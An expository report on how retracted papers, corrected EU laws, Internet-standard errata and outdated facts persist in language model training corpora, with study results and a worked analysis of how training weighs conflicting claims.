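# Superseded and retracted knowledge in language model training data

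## What superseded and retracted knowledge is

Language models learn from text written over many years, and some of its claims no longer hold. Journals retract papers, medical bodies rewrite guidelines, regulators withdraw approvals, legislators amend laws and programmers remove old functions from their software. The old documents mostly stay in place. A superseded claim is a statement that was once accepted or in force but has since been replaced by another. The original statement is the old version, and its replacement is the new version. The announcement of the change, here called a status notice, is often a separate document, so a model can train on the old claim without ever training on the notice.

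One example of retracted knowledge is a report that the medical journal *The Lancet* published in 2006 on the death of a baby boy whose mother had a prescription for Tylenol with codeine, which the body converts to morphine. The first author, the pharmacologist Gideon Koren of Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, used the case for years to argue that codeine can kill breastfed infants. The journal retracted the report on November 19, 2026. An institutional investigation had concluded that the authors falsified it by omitting key data, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet retracts report by former SickKids pediatrician on infant's death* (2026). *The fallout of a Lancet study retracted* (Alberga, 2026) lists the omitted data as the concentrations of codeine and acetaminophen in the infant's blood and the presence of codeine in his stomach, both of which bear on how the drug reached him.

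The paper stayed in circulation after its retraction. *Pharmacogenetics of morphine poisoning in a breastfed neonate of a codeine-prescribed mother* (2006) still has its own record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, with index terms for morphine poisoning and the adverse effects of breastfeeding. The title alone asserts the claim. The retraction notice is a separate publication, and no copy of the PubMed record from before November can contain it. Sometimes the full text also stays available. In May 2026, Elsevier retracted a study that had tied sudden infant death to vaccination. Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts study tying sudden infant death syndrome to vaccinations* (2026) reports that readers could still see the whole article in the PDF, under a "removed" watermark. A program that extracts plain text from PDFs can easily lose a watermark.

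A retraction also doesn't correct the other papers that repeat the claim. The pharmacologist David Juurlink, who asked *The Lancet* in 2020 to retract the report, told Retraction Watch that it served as "the foundation of an entire branch of pediatric pharmacology that shouldn't exist" (*Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk*, 2026). In 2010 Koren co-authored a column, "Baby Boy Blue", in a Canadian paediatric journal. It presented a fictionalised case without a disclaimer and, according to the Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’: Pediatric journal’s fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies*, circulated as real evidence and drove years of warnings against codeine for breastfeeding mothers. In *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report*, Parvaz Madadi, a former student of Koren's who co-authored several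 papers with him on the subject, recounts being among those who eventually asked for the retraction. A corpus that includes the 2026 notice will still include twenty years of text that treats the report as true.

### Four kinds of change

The word "outdated" covers four different situations, and a remedy that suits one can fail on another.

Some claims were wrong when they were published. The codeine report was one of these, according to the investigation's findings, and others are simple mistakes in official texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) collects many such mistakes. The French text of a 2002 European directive required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, when the correct period is two. RFC 3390, one of the numbered documents that define how the Internet works, allowed a connection to start with a "larger" window where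 the right word was "smaller". An erratum or corrigendum (the EU's term for a published correction) supplies the right words, whereas a retraction usually withdraws a claim without replacing it.

A retraction also does not always mean that the claim was false. Among 12,651 retracted papers that Gracia matched by title and year to a scientific corpus, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27 percent, plagiarism for 11 percent and duplicate publication for 10 percent. A plagiarised result can be correct. In October 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a paper on Long COVID treatments because the authors had left out the dosing of one drug, metformin. The journal published a new version the same day (Retraction Watch, *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial*, 2026). A retraction is a judgment about a document, so what it implies about any particular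 claim in that document depends on the reason for it.

Other claims were sound until better evidence superseded them. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors, recommended daily low-dose aspirin to many people in their fifties at raised risk of heart disease. In 2022, drawing on newer trials, it left the choice to individual judgment for people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk and advised against starting at 60 or over. Guidelines like this are replaced by newer ones rather than retracted. Systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the trials on a question, are likewise updated when new trial results appear.

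A decision can also make a true claim false. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, a drug against preterm birth, in 2011, so "The FDA has approved Makena" was true for about twelve years, until the agency withdrew the approval in April 2023. An amendment to a law similarly changes the rule from a given date onward, whereas a corrigendum gives the wording the law should have had all along. In 2022, the maintainers of pandas, a widely used Python library for tables of data, deprecated a function for adding rows, meaning that it still worked but that programmers should stop using it. They removed it in 2023, so code from 2020 that calls the function was correct when written but fails on a current installation.

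In the last situation, a statement goes out of date without any error or notice. "Angela Merkel is the chancellor of Germany" was true from November 2005 to December 2021, so a 2015 newspaper article containing that sentence needs no correction, but its reader needs to know the date. A date cue (words in a question that fix the time meant, such as "As of 2015") makes the old answer correct again. A date cue doesn't make the codeine report's claim correct, because although many doctors believed it in 2015, the evidence was no better then than it is now.

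Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. The FDA's withdrawal of Makena was a decision, but the agency made it because a later trial had failed to confirm the drug's benefit.

### Who records the changes

Retracted papers are unusually well documented. Each journal publishes its own notices, some of which stop short of retraction. *The Lancet* attached an expression of concern, a formal warning of doubts, to the codeine report in February 2026, nine months before retracting it. Journals can also issue notices in bulk. *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026, and its publisher had earlier put "under investigation" notices on more than 1,000 articles, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026).

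Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions, built the standard database of them. Crossref, the organisation through which publishers register the permanent identifiers of their papers, acquired the database in September 2023 and made it open. At the time, Crossref counted 43,000 entries in the database and 14,000 retractions in its own records, or about 50,000 in total after removing duplicates. Retraction Watch (2026) reported that the database had passed 63,000 retractions by February 2026, and it put the total at over 68,000 in mid-November 2026. The library of Hamburg's technical university, TUHH (2026), reports more than 10,000 retractions in 2023 alone, a record at the time.

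The usual figure for retractions is over 68,000, but the number depends on what is counted. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* describes an open database of more than 130,000 publications retracted or withdrawn since 2000, drawn from Crossref, Google Scholar, PubMed and other indexes. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Baas, 2025) started with the 55,237 items in the Retraction Watch database in August 2024 and kept 39,468. It excluded entries that were not retractions, retractions clearly not due to author error, papers that journals had republished, and entries with no match in the citation index Scopus.

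Registers can also disagree about a single paper. In a forum post, *Retracted articles* (2026), a user of the reference manager Zotero described an article that the publisher and Crossref both marked as retracted, with a date of December 1, 2025, but for which Zotero showed no warning. The user suspected that Zotero drew only on the Retraction Watch list, which had last changed on March 30, 2026. If that is right, anyone who screens a training corpus against only one list will miss the retractions it omits.

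Outside science, record-keeping is more scattered. The European Union publishes corrigenda in its Official Journal and leaves the original publication unchanged. Its legal database, EUR-Lex, offers consolidated versions that include the corrections. The RFC Editor, which publishes the Internet's standards, keeps a list of errata and marks the ones it accepts "Verified". Both sources are structured enough for a program to use, and Gracia relied on that.

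In medicine, Cochrane, a non-profit network that produces systematic reviews, publishes each updated review as a new version and keeps the earlier ones in its library. National bodies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence replace their own guidelines, and drug regulators announce withdrawals on their websites and in official gazettes. The United States ran a public register of guidelines from many organisations, the National Guideline Clearinghouse, until it lost its funding in 2018. Software maintainers record deprecations in release notes, in documentation and often in a warning that appears when the old code runs. No official register tracks sentences that name a former office-holder as the current one. Editors update the encyclopaedia entry, but old news stories stay as they were.

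### How a model comes to hold the old version

A language model starts out with no knowledge of any of this. Its developers first assemble a training corpus, a very large body of text, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then compares that forecast with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual token becomes a little more probable the next time. The usual measure of error for each token is

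loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

The loss is about 4.6 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if it gave it 0.5. Training repeats this calculation over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions, but most of its factual knowledge comes from this first stage.

That formula has no term for a claim's truth or status. If a corpus contains the sentence "codeine in breast milk can be fatal to infants" in forty articles, the procedure pushes the model towards that sentence forty times, regardless of what any journal later decided. A retraction notice is one more text to predict, and it lowers the model's confidence in the old claim only to the extent that the model learns to connect the two. That connection is harder to learn when the notice gives a title and a journal reference without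 repeating the claim.

The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the corpus. A model with a June 2026 cutoff cannot have been trained on the codeine retraction, which came later, though its corpus could include the February expression of concern. A model can also give the old version of something that changed years before its cutoff, because the new version was missing from its corpus or rare in it. Newer training data fixes the errors caused by the cutoff but may not fix those caused by missing or rare text.

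A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, and a closed-book test allows it to use nothing else. With retrieval, which many current assistants can use, a search system finds documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use text from after its training cutoff. Retrieval alone does not solve the problem of superseded and retracted knowledge, because a search for codeine and breastfeeding can return the 2006 report as easily as the notice that withdrew it.

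Gracia tested five models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba, none of them among the strongest of late 2026, on 59 questions where the published version of an official EU text differs from the corrected one. Answering from stored knowledge, the models committed to one version in 127 of 295 answers, and 57 of those (45 percent) gave the erroneous version. Only one of the 295 was an explicit admission of not knowing. When shown both passages side by side, the models picked the corrected one 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. When each passage also carried its date and a label marking it as original or corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly in 99 to 100 percent of cases, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, in 65 percent.

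Gracia concedes that this is an easy test, because the prompt told the models that one passage came from a corrigendum. The study also had no control questions on uncorrected passages, so the 45 percent figure cannot show how much worse the models do on corrected text than on any obscure legal detail. Still, the larger models could clearly use a text's status when they were given it, and they mostly guessed without it.

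Some papers on language models use "retraction" to mean a model taking back its own earlier answer, as when a chatbot admits a mistake after a user objects. In this report, the word always means a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper.

The subject raises three questions. The first is what superseded or retracted text the training data contain. Gracia estimates that a single scientific corpus, peS2o, holds about 12,200 retracted papers. The second is what models do with such text, and whether they can tell that it no longer holds. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models described only 12 to 18 percent of 161 high-profile retracted articles as retracted. The third is what developers and users can do about it, whether by dating and labelling the training text, changing a model after training,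 or supplying the current status of a paper or claim when the model answers.

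## How much corrected and retracted text is in training data

Developers of the strongest language models rarely publish their training corpora, so outsiders looking for old versions of claims have to search open datasets instead. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released one such dataset, *Dolma*, partly to make such research possible. It contains three trillion tokens of English web pages, papers, code, books and encyclopaedia articles. The most direct measurement to date is by Gracia, who in October 2026 searched four open datasets for text that an official body had already corrected or a journal had retracted.

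The method relies on official corrections, most of which quote both the original and the corrected wording. A corrigendum to an EU act gives the words as printed and the words to read instead, so a program can check which wording a dataset's copy of the act contains. Gracia extracted 5,673 corrections from corrigenda that correct only the French, Italian or English version of an act. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2024), for example, contains a corrigendum that corrects only the French text of a directive on corporate sustainability reporting. Verified errata to Internet standards also give both wordings. Retractions give no replacement wording, so for science the program matched the titles and years of retracted papers instead.

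| Dataset | Contents | Searched for | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurlexResources | EU legal acts | 2,082 corrections to EU acts | 1,989 in erroneous form (95.5%) |
| FineWeb-2, French and Italian | 599 million web pages | 1,764 corrections to EU acts | at least 124 errors copied (7.0%) |
| FineWeb, a sample | 147.6 million English web pages | 2,321 verified errata to Internet standards | 60 errors copied (2.6%) |
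| peS2o | 39 million academic papers and abstracts | 38,422 retracted papers | about 12,200 present (32%) |

String matching only finds candidates, which then have to be read. In this study, Anthropic's AI model Claude did nearly all of the reading. It classified the corrections, wrote the test questions and judged the answers. Other Claude sessions then checked samples of this work against a pass mark set in advance, typically 27 cases out of 30. Six of these checks failed. Gracia reports each failure and what followed, but a model that checks its own readings can make the same mistake twice. The plan called for a lawyer to review how serious the errors were, but ChatGPT and Gemini did this instead, and they could see Claude's classifications. The one human reviewer, a law student, read the legal examples, six model answers and three sentences of the discussion.

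Before each step, Gracia wrote down the question, the pass mark and a predicted result, and anchored a hash of the file in the Bitcoin blockchain to prove its date. For three of the steps, the anchor arrived 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so only Gracia's own logs support the claim that the file came first. Gracia also has a commercial interest in evidence that models lack official corrections. Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the study's measuring instrument and knowledge tools for businesses, and has filed patent applications. The scripts, readings and proofs are public, so others can check them.

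### Errors in EU law

EurlexResources is part of MultiLegalPile, a multilingual corpus for training legal models. Gracia tested it on the 3,847 corrections to acts published up to the end of 2021. The dataset contained the relevant act for 2,960 of them, and in 2,082 cases the search could tell the erroneous wording from the corrected one. The dataset had the erroneous wording in 1,989 of those, or 95.5 percent. The share was 95.4 percent in French, 95.0 percent in Italian and 98.5 percent in English, though the search could test only 199 of the 457 English corrections. The first version of the search rule failed its check, getting 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia changed the rule after reading the failures and used the new version for the 95.5 percent figure. The new version got all 30 cases right in a fresh sample.

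The result is close to 100 percent because EurlexResources holds acts as the Official Journal first printed them, and Gracia found no corrigendum among the 337,204 documents checked. Any collection built that way will keep almost every error in the originals. The result therefore reflects how the text was collected, not the share of EU law that is faulty. The 1,989 errors are a small part of a very large dataset.

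Many of the errors are trivial. Claude sorted a random sample of 100 into eight classes, and 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the competent authority or the scope of a provision. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and excluding it leaves 20. Twenty-one of the 46 are in acts still in force in October 2026.

One such error remains in the first printing of the French text of a European Union directive on the working time of lorry and coach drivers. Article 9 of the English text, *Directive 2002/15/EC* (2002), requires employers to keep records of drivers' hours for "at least two years" after the period covered. The French text, *Directive 2002/15/CE* (2002), originally gave the period as "au moins un an" (at least one year), so an employer who relied on it could throw records away a year too early. A corrigendum later changed the French to two years but did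 not alter the original page.

Copies of the page did not change either. A French Senate report on the bill that ratified a 2004 ordinance on working time in transport reprints the directive in an annex with the one-year period, and a Senate website still hosts the report. A crawler that collects the file gets a clean, official-looking French text of a rule that EU law does not contain. A corpus with both languages then contains both periods, and neither document shows which one applies.

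### Copies on the web

Gracia also looked for these errors on ordinary web pages. An initial method for estimating how widely they circulate failed its check twice, so Gracia replaced it with a simpler count. For each correction with candidate pages in FineWeb-2, Claude read up to five of them in random order, stopping when one reproduced the erroneous passage. It found such a page for 124 of 1,764 corrections, and a further check lowered the count to about 116, or 7 percent. Gracia had predicted at least 20 percent.

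The count is a minimum, because an error could also appear on pages after the fifth, which nobody read. Copies of the error turned up for 104 of 943 Italian corrections and 20 of 821 French ones. The confirmed pages came from 85 sites, and 113 of the 124 errors appeared outside the EU's own websites. A developer who replaced every act from EUR-Lex with its consolidated version would still collect most of these errors.

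Internet standards showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In a sample of about one page in 150 from the English FineWeb, the erroneous passages for 60 verified errata still appeared on pages crawled more than a month after the mistakes were reported. The editors had classed 38 of the 60 as technical. In one of them, a standard from the 1990s gives the number 51 for the option that specifies a message's type in DHCP, the protocol by which computers obtain network addresses. The right number is 53, and option 51 is for how long a computer may keep its address. Only two of the 60 also had their corrected text on a later page.

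Gracia counted 60 errors using the date each was reported. A stricter variant, which Gracia had also registered in advance, uses the date each erratum was last updated and leaves only two of the 60. Most of the drop comes from a 2019 migration that changed the update date of many old errata. The report date is the more sensible choice, but the count of 60 is still uncertain.

### Retracted papers in a scientific corpus

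peS2o is the academic part of Dolma. It consists of about 8 million full papers and 30 million records with only a title and an abstract, all published by early January 2023. Gracia searched it for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, so a retraction notice already existed for every one of them when the corpus closed. The search needed a title of at least 30 characters that no other paper shared.

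The search returned 12,651 matches. The first check failed because only 25 of 30 matches were correct. This time Gracia kept the rule and measured its error rate. In 150 new cases, 145 matches were correct, which reduces the estimated total to about 12,229, with a plausible range from 11,694 to 12,470. That is about one in three of the papers searched. In health and biology the share is 48 percent, or about 8,800 papers. An abstract alone counts as a match, so the corpus may hold fewer than 12,200 complete articles.

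For 115 of the 145 confirmed matches (79 percent), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. If that share holds across the corpus, a model could train on roughly 9,700 retracted papers with no sign of their status. That is only about one document in 4,000 in peS2o. But only a handful of papers bear on a question about a particular drug or gene, so a single retracted paper among them can matter despite the low overall proportion.

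The notices also cited a paper mill (a business that sells fabricated manuscripts) or manipulated peer review for 22 percent of the matched papers, duplicated or manipulated images for 17 percent, and falsified or invented data for 7 percent. The percentages overlap because one notice often gives several reasons.

Developers can also give such papers more weight by repeating them during training. Soldaini and colleagues describe repeating knowledge-rich sources as common practice, and when peS2o is repeated, its retracted papers are repeated along with the sound ones. One of the mixtures they tested used every paper, book and encyclopaedia article twice, which raised papers and encyclopaedia articles from 2.5 percent of the mixture to 4.9 percent. Another, modelled on the recipe for an earlier DeepMind system, raised their share to 24.2 percent.

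### Why the notices go missing

The correction and retraction notices were public before data collection for the corpus ended. They are missing because of how people publish them and how developers build datasets.

A status notice is usually a separate, very short document. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Directive 2002/62/EC* (2002) has fewer than ninety words, most of them the title of the directive it corrects. It replaces "tall craft" with "all craft" in a table on page 59. Without the directive, neither a reader nor a model trained on the corrigendum would learn anything about the rule. The two documents share a reference number, but neither contains a sentence saying that the restriction covers boats of every size.

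Short documents also tend to fail the filters. *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) kept a full paper only if it had a title, an abstract, at least 500 words and at least five paragraphs. It kept a record without full text only if the abstract had at least 50 words. A typical retraction notice is a paragraph or two with no abstract, so it fails both tests. The rules work well for removing scanning errors and fragments, but they are also more likely to keep a retracted paper than the notice that withdraws it.

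The same processing removes figures, tables and reference lists. A reference list is one of the few places where a later paper may mark an earlier one as retracted, and the only place that links the two by name in a fixed format. Gracia tried to count the papers in peS2o that cite retracted work, but only three of the 3,001 papers checked had a references section. The count was therefore impossible, and its check failed with 19 out of 30.

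Dolma can also contain outdated text because its sources are copies from particular dates and don't include later changes. Its Wikipedia text is from March 20, 2023, and it includes C4, an older web corpus crawled in April 2019. If a journal retracted a paper in 2021, the C4 copy of any page about it predates the retraction. For the rest of the web text, Soldaini and colleagues combined 25 crawls made between 2020 and 2023 and kept only one copy of each web address, which removed 53 percent of documents. The copy they kept may not be the latest, so a page corrected in 2022 can remain in the corpus as it was in 2020.

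Removing repeated text can also remove retraction notices. At one stage, the Dolma pipeline deletes about 70 percent of all paragraphs because they recur across many pages. Most of these are headers and navigation menus. A publisher's standard sentence that an article has been withdrawn also repeats word for word on every affected page, so such a program cannot distinguish it from a header.

Some notices get through. Publishers sometimes put "RETRACTED:" at the start of a paper's title, as they had for three articles in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, and titles survive all of these steps. News stories about famous frauds survive too. This is probably why the remaining 21 percent of the retracted papers in peS2o have some mention of their status. The documents carry no other labels, but Dolma keeps each paper's identifier in the scholarly index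 Semantic Scholar, so a developer could match the papers to a retraction database and drop or mark the retracted ones.

### Citations and Wikipedia articles that still rely on retracted papers

Authors continue to cite papers after they are retracted, and each citation can repeat the retracted claim in a new document that has not been retracted.

After the failed count in peS2o, Gracia measured citations to retracted papers in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications. Gracia drew 400 papers at random from 52,975 that journals had retracted at least two years earlier, and found 397 in the index. Of these, 212, or 53 percent, have at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. There were 2,210 such citations in all, but 637 went to a single paper, and the median was one. OpenAlex marks 392 of the 397 as retracted, so authors who looked those papers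 up there could have seen the warning.

Researchers can cite a paper without believing it, so Claude tried to check how the citing papers used the retracted work. This also failed, because publishers' sites blocked Claude and it could confirm only 24 of 32 citations. None of those 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Gracia presents them as individual cases, and 24 papers are too few to support a general conclusion.

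There is better evidence for Wikipedia, which nearly every open training corpus includes. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers on 900 English pages, counting each paper once per page. They went through 824,079 revisions of those pages to see when editors had added each citation and whether they had later dealt with it. Editors had added 608 of the citations before the retraction and 237 afterwards without any warning in the text. In the other 336, the article stated from the outset that the paper had been retracted, often because the retraction was the reason to mention it.

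That leaves 845 citations that needed repair. By October 2024 editors had removed 464 of them and added a warning in the text to 103, while 278, about a third, were unchanged. Half of the citations took longer than 1,344 days to repair, counted from the day the paper was both retracted and on the page. The longest had stood for more than sixteen years. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. Papers with more academic citations took longer to disappear, and the researchers suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

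Retracted work is also most over-represented in medicine. Wikipedia cites 2.2 percent of retracted papers in the health sciences, compared with 0.64 percent of other papers in the field. Part of the gap must come from articles about scandals, which are right to cite the retracted papers, but the delay in correcting the other citations is harder to excuse.

Many of the 278 open cases carry a warning, because a program called RetractionBot adds a notice to the entry in the reference section. Shi and colleagues did not count this as a repair, reasoning that most readers never scroll down to the references. That standard is strict for human readers but about right for a training corpus. Dolma's Wikipedia text was extracted with WikiExtractor, a common tool that discards footnotes and reference lists by default. The corpus therefore includes the sentence that relies on the retracted paper but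 not the bot's warning.

A corpus can therefore contain a retracted claim many times without containing the retracted paper. The count of 12,200 papers in peS2o excludes the review articles, encyclopaedia entries and web pages that repeat their results, and nobody has counted those.

### What models answered about the corrected passages

Finding an error in a dataset does not show that any model learned it, so Gracia also ran the closed-book test described earlier on five models. They ranged in size from Mistral 7B, which is small enough for a laptop, to Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 (45 percent) gave the erroneous one.

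The models did about as well as chance. Because five models answered the same questions, the plausible range for the error share is 31 to 60 percent, which includes 50. The figure is therefore no evidence that models prefer the published error, but it does show that they cannot be relied on to know the correction. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the lowest error share, 37 percent, and Qwen3 had the highest, 50 percent.

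The answers were not pure chance, however. On three questions all five models gave the erroneous version, and on six they all gave the corrected one. With 127 committed answers, at most 25 questions can have been answered by all five models, and independent coin tosses would agree on one or two of those, not nine. One of the three shared errors concerns plastics in contact with food. The models answered that a test with one of the standard substitute foods is not mandatory, which matches the regulation as first published, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. The models may have trained on the published text, or they may have inferred the answer from how such rules are usually written, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations.

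Errors were also more common when the correction changed the scope of a rule (41 of 77 committed answers) than when it changed a figure, authority, cross-reference or meaning (16 of 50). Scope corrections account for most of the 57 errors, but they are again the category where it is least clear what counts as an error. Gracia also concedes that the short prompt pushed the models to answer. A chatbot that may hedge or search would do so more often.

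In the side-by-side test, the models picked the corrected passage 53 percent of the time, and adding the name of the act and the place of the passage made no difference. The reason is that the models chose largely by position. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the four larger models picked the second passage in 82 to 95 percent of cases. A model that always picked the second passage would score exactly 50 percent. The same passage was chosen in both orders for only 44 of 236 pairs.

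Dates and labels raised the overall figure to 93 percent. The larger models made the same choice in both orders for 235 of 236 pairs. Models that had given the erroneous version from memory now chose the corrected one in 91 percent of cases. However, the label was in the prompt. The same label on a passage in a training corpus might have a much weaker effect, which this test did not measure.

### From the data to the answers

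The errors are in the datasets, and models sometimes repeat them, but the models may have picked them up elsewhere or guessed. Gracia tried to settle this by comparing XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that Meta trained on web text, with the same model after further training on MultiLegalPile, which includes EurlexResources. If the dataset teaches the errors, the further-trained model should lean towards them more than the base model does.

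Both are masked language models, which learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on either side of it. To score a passage, the program hides each token in turn and adds up how well the model recovers it:

score = sum over all tokens of log p(token | all the other tokens in the passage)

The model assigns a higher probability to the version with the higher score. Over 1,602 pairs, the legal model scored the erroneous version higher in 53.0 percent and the base model in 54.6 percent. Gracia had predicted that the legal model's rate would be at least five percentage points higher than the base model's, but it was 1.6 points lower, a difference well within chance. This score favours shorter passages because every extra token lowers the total. After dividing by length to correct for this, the legal model's rate was 4.1 points lower than the base model's, again contrary to Gracia's prediction.

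Gracia correctly concludes that the study does not show that the models' answers come from the datasets, but the null result does not rule this out either. The two versions of a passage often differ by a single word, and the passage may appear only once or twice in a very large corpus, so a real effect could be too small to detect. The base model had already trained on web pages, some of which may contain the same errors. The comparison also did not include any of the five models that answered the questions. Their developers do not publish their training data, so it is unknown whether it included EurlexResources or peS2o.

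A convincing test would need two models that are identical except that one was trained on the erroneous wording of the passages at issue and the other on the corrected wording. The experimenter would also need to control how many times those passages are repeated.

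## How training settles between an old claim and a new one

Even without tracing answers to particular documents, one can work out from the training objective what a model should do with a corpus that contradicts itself. Take an invented drug whose recommended dose has changed. A corpus contains 1,000 documents with the words "The recommended daily dose is". In 900 of them the old dose comes next, and in 100 the new one. Nothing earlier in the text shows which kind of document it is, so the model has to assign the same probabilities in all 1,000. If it gives the old dose a probability of p and the new dose 1 − p, its average loss is

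L(p) = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

The loss is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that treats the doses as equally likely (p = 0.5) has a loss of 0.69. A model that is nearly certain of the majority dose (p = 0.99) has a loss of 0.47, because each of the 100 documents with the new dose costs it 4.6. The minimum lies where the slope of L is zero:

−0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.9

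The loss there is about 0.33, and more training cannot lower it, because the context does not determine which dose follows. By the same calculation, when contexts are indistinguishable, the loss for any split is lowest if the model reproduces the proportions in the data.

A chatbot that always gives the most likely continuation gives the old dose every time, and would do so even if only 51 percent of the documents gave that dose. A chatbot that samples from its probabilities gives the new dose about one time in ten. Each dose's share is measured in the training data, so a source that developers include twice counts twice.

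Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested the simplest case, an even split, in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They trained four open models further on short biographies of invented people, 1,000 of whom had two biographies that differed in one fact, such as the university they attended. They also trained a copy of each model on only one biography per person. In its last layers, the copy put nearly all the probability on one answer, whereas in the model trained on contradictory biographies, probability shifted onto competing answers. This result fits the calculation, but the study tested no uneven splits, and its largest model had 4 billion parameters.

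### What dates change

Now suppose every document shows its date. Of the 900 documents with the old dose, 800 predate the change. After the change, 100 documents repeat the old dose and 100 give the new one.

| Documents | Old dose | New dose | Best probability for the old dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 800 | 0 | 1.0 |
| After the change | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| All, with no dates | 900 | 100 | 0.9 |

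The model can now predict the 800 early documents perfectly, and it has a loss of 0.69 on the other 200. The average falls from 0.33 to 0.14, a saving of 0.19 nats. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, derive the general rule. The loss that a model saves by seeing the year equals the conditional mutual information between the year and the value, which measures how much the year reveals about the answer once the model knows which fact is at issue:

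loss without the year − loss with the year = MI(value; year | fact)

A late date cue in the question therefore raises the probability of the new dose from 10 percent to 50 percent. But old claims repeated after the change still count. If 150 later documents repeated the old dose, it would remain the most likely answer even for the latest date, however well the model had learned that the first 800 documents were old. A question with no date is harder still, because the model must infer which period it belongs to, and most of its training text comes from before the change.

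Old claims often keep appearing after they have been superseded, as authors go on citing retracted papers and crawlers go on collecting old pages. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) used web crawls from March 2024 to mid-2025 to continue training six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, giving each model crawls from after its cutoff. Only about 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in these crawls were new. The rest were known pages, which may or may not have changed. Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their cutoff, and five also improved on questions about earlier events. The researchers attribute the second gain mainly to repeated training on the old pages. They count this as a benefit, which it is for facts that still hold. The same repetition should also reinforce superseded claims, although they did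 not test that. Because crawls include so many old pages, the date of a crawl is a poor substitute for the date the text was written.

### Source and style

Any feature that goes together with one version of a claim, such as a date, can help a model predict which version comes next. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues looked for such features using biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two contradictory sets of facts, and each set appeared in five texts written in its own style. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on all the texts and counted how often it gave the higher probability to each style's version.

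When both versions of a claim appeared equally often, the model preferred the one from newspaper-style text in 63.9 percent of comparisons with novel-style text and 60.7 percent of those with social media posts. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It preferred the version from correctly spelled text over the one from misspelled text 59.5 percent of the time. Writing the test sentences in the style of a novel made no real difference, so the model was not simply matching the style of the question. The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version for 80 percent of birth dates but only 55 percent of employers.

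Li and colleagues proposed that models learn these preferences because formal text tends to agree with the rest of the corpus, so its style helps predict what other documents will contain. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and opened each biography with the name of a newspaper from one group. For some of the people, additional biographies with no named source supported one group's version. When the two groups had equal support, the model favoured neither. When group A had more support, the model also came to favour A's version for people with no additional biographies. The researchers also reversed the preference for newspapers over novels by including nine supporting texts that agreed with the novels for every one that agreed with the newspapers.

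In a variant, both groups cited the same invented paper, *Global News*, and differed only in the volume number, with group A below 1,000 and group B above it. The majority agreed with the lower-numbered volumes, and the model learned to favour those, which for a real periodical would be the earlier issues. This resembles the case of a superseded claim, where most documents agree with the older sources. In a real corpus, though, a model might instead favour a source that keeps its pages current, because most facts don't change and such a source will agree with other documents on nearly everything. The experiment used the volume number only as a stand-in for time, and it cannot show which tendency is stronger.

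An earlier study had found a similar effect with meaningless labels. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, marked statements with one of two random strings. The first string always marked statements that agreed with the other training data, and the second always marked statements that didn't. When the researchers then trained the model on new statements, it absorbed more from those with the first string. The differences were small but significant, and became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters.

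Style does little to separate an old guideline from its replacement, since the same kind of committee writes both. Style may work against the correction of a retracted paper, because the paper has the formal prose that models favour, while the first criticism of it often appears in blog posts and on social media. This is an inference from experiments on synthetic text, and Li and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to real data. They also tested only fine-tuning, not pretraining on a full corpus.

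### Order of exposure

The calculation for the two doses assumes that documents come in random order, as they do in most training runs. If a model is instead trained on its corpus from the oldest text to the newest, the newest text has the strongest influence on the final weights.

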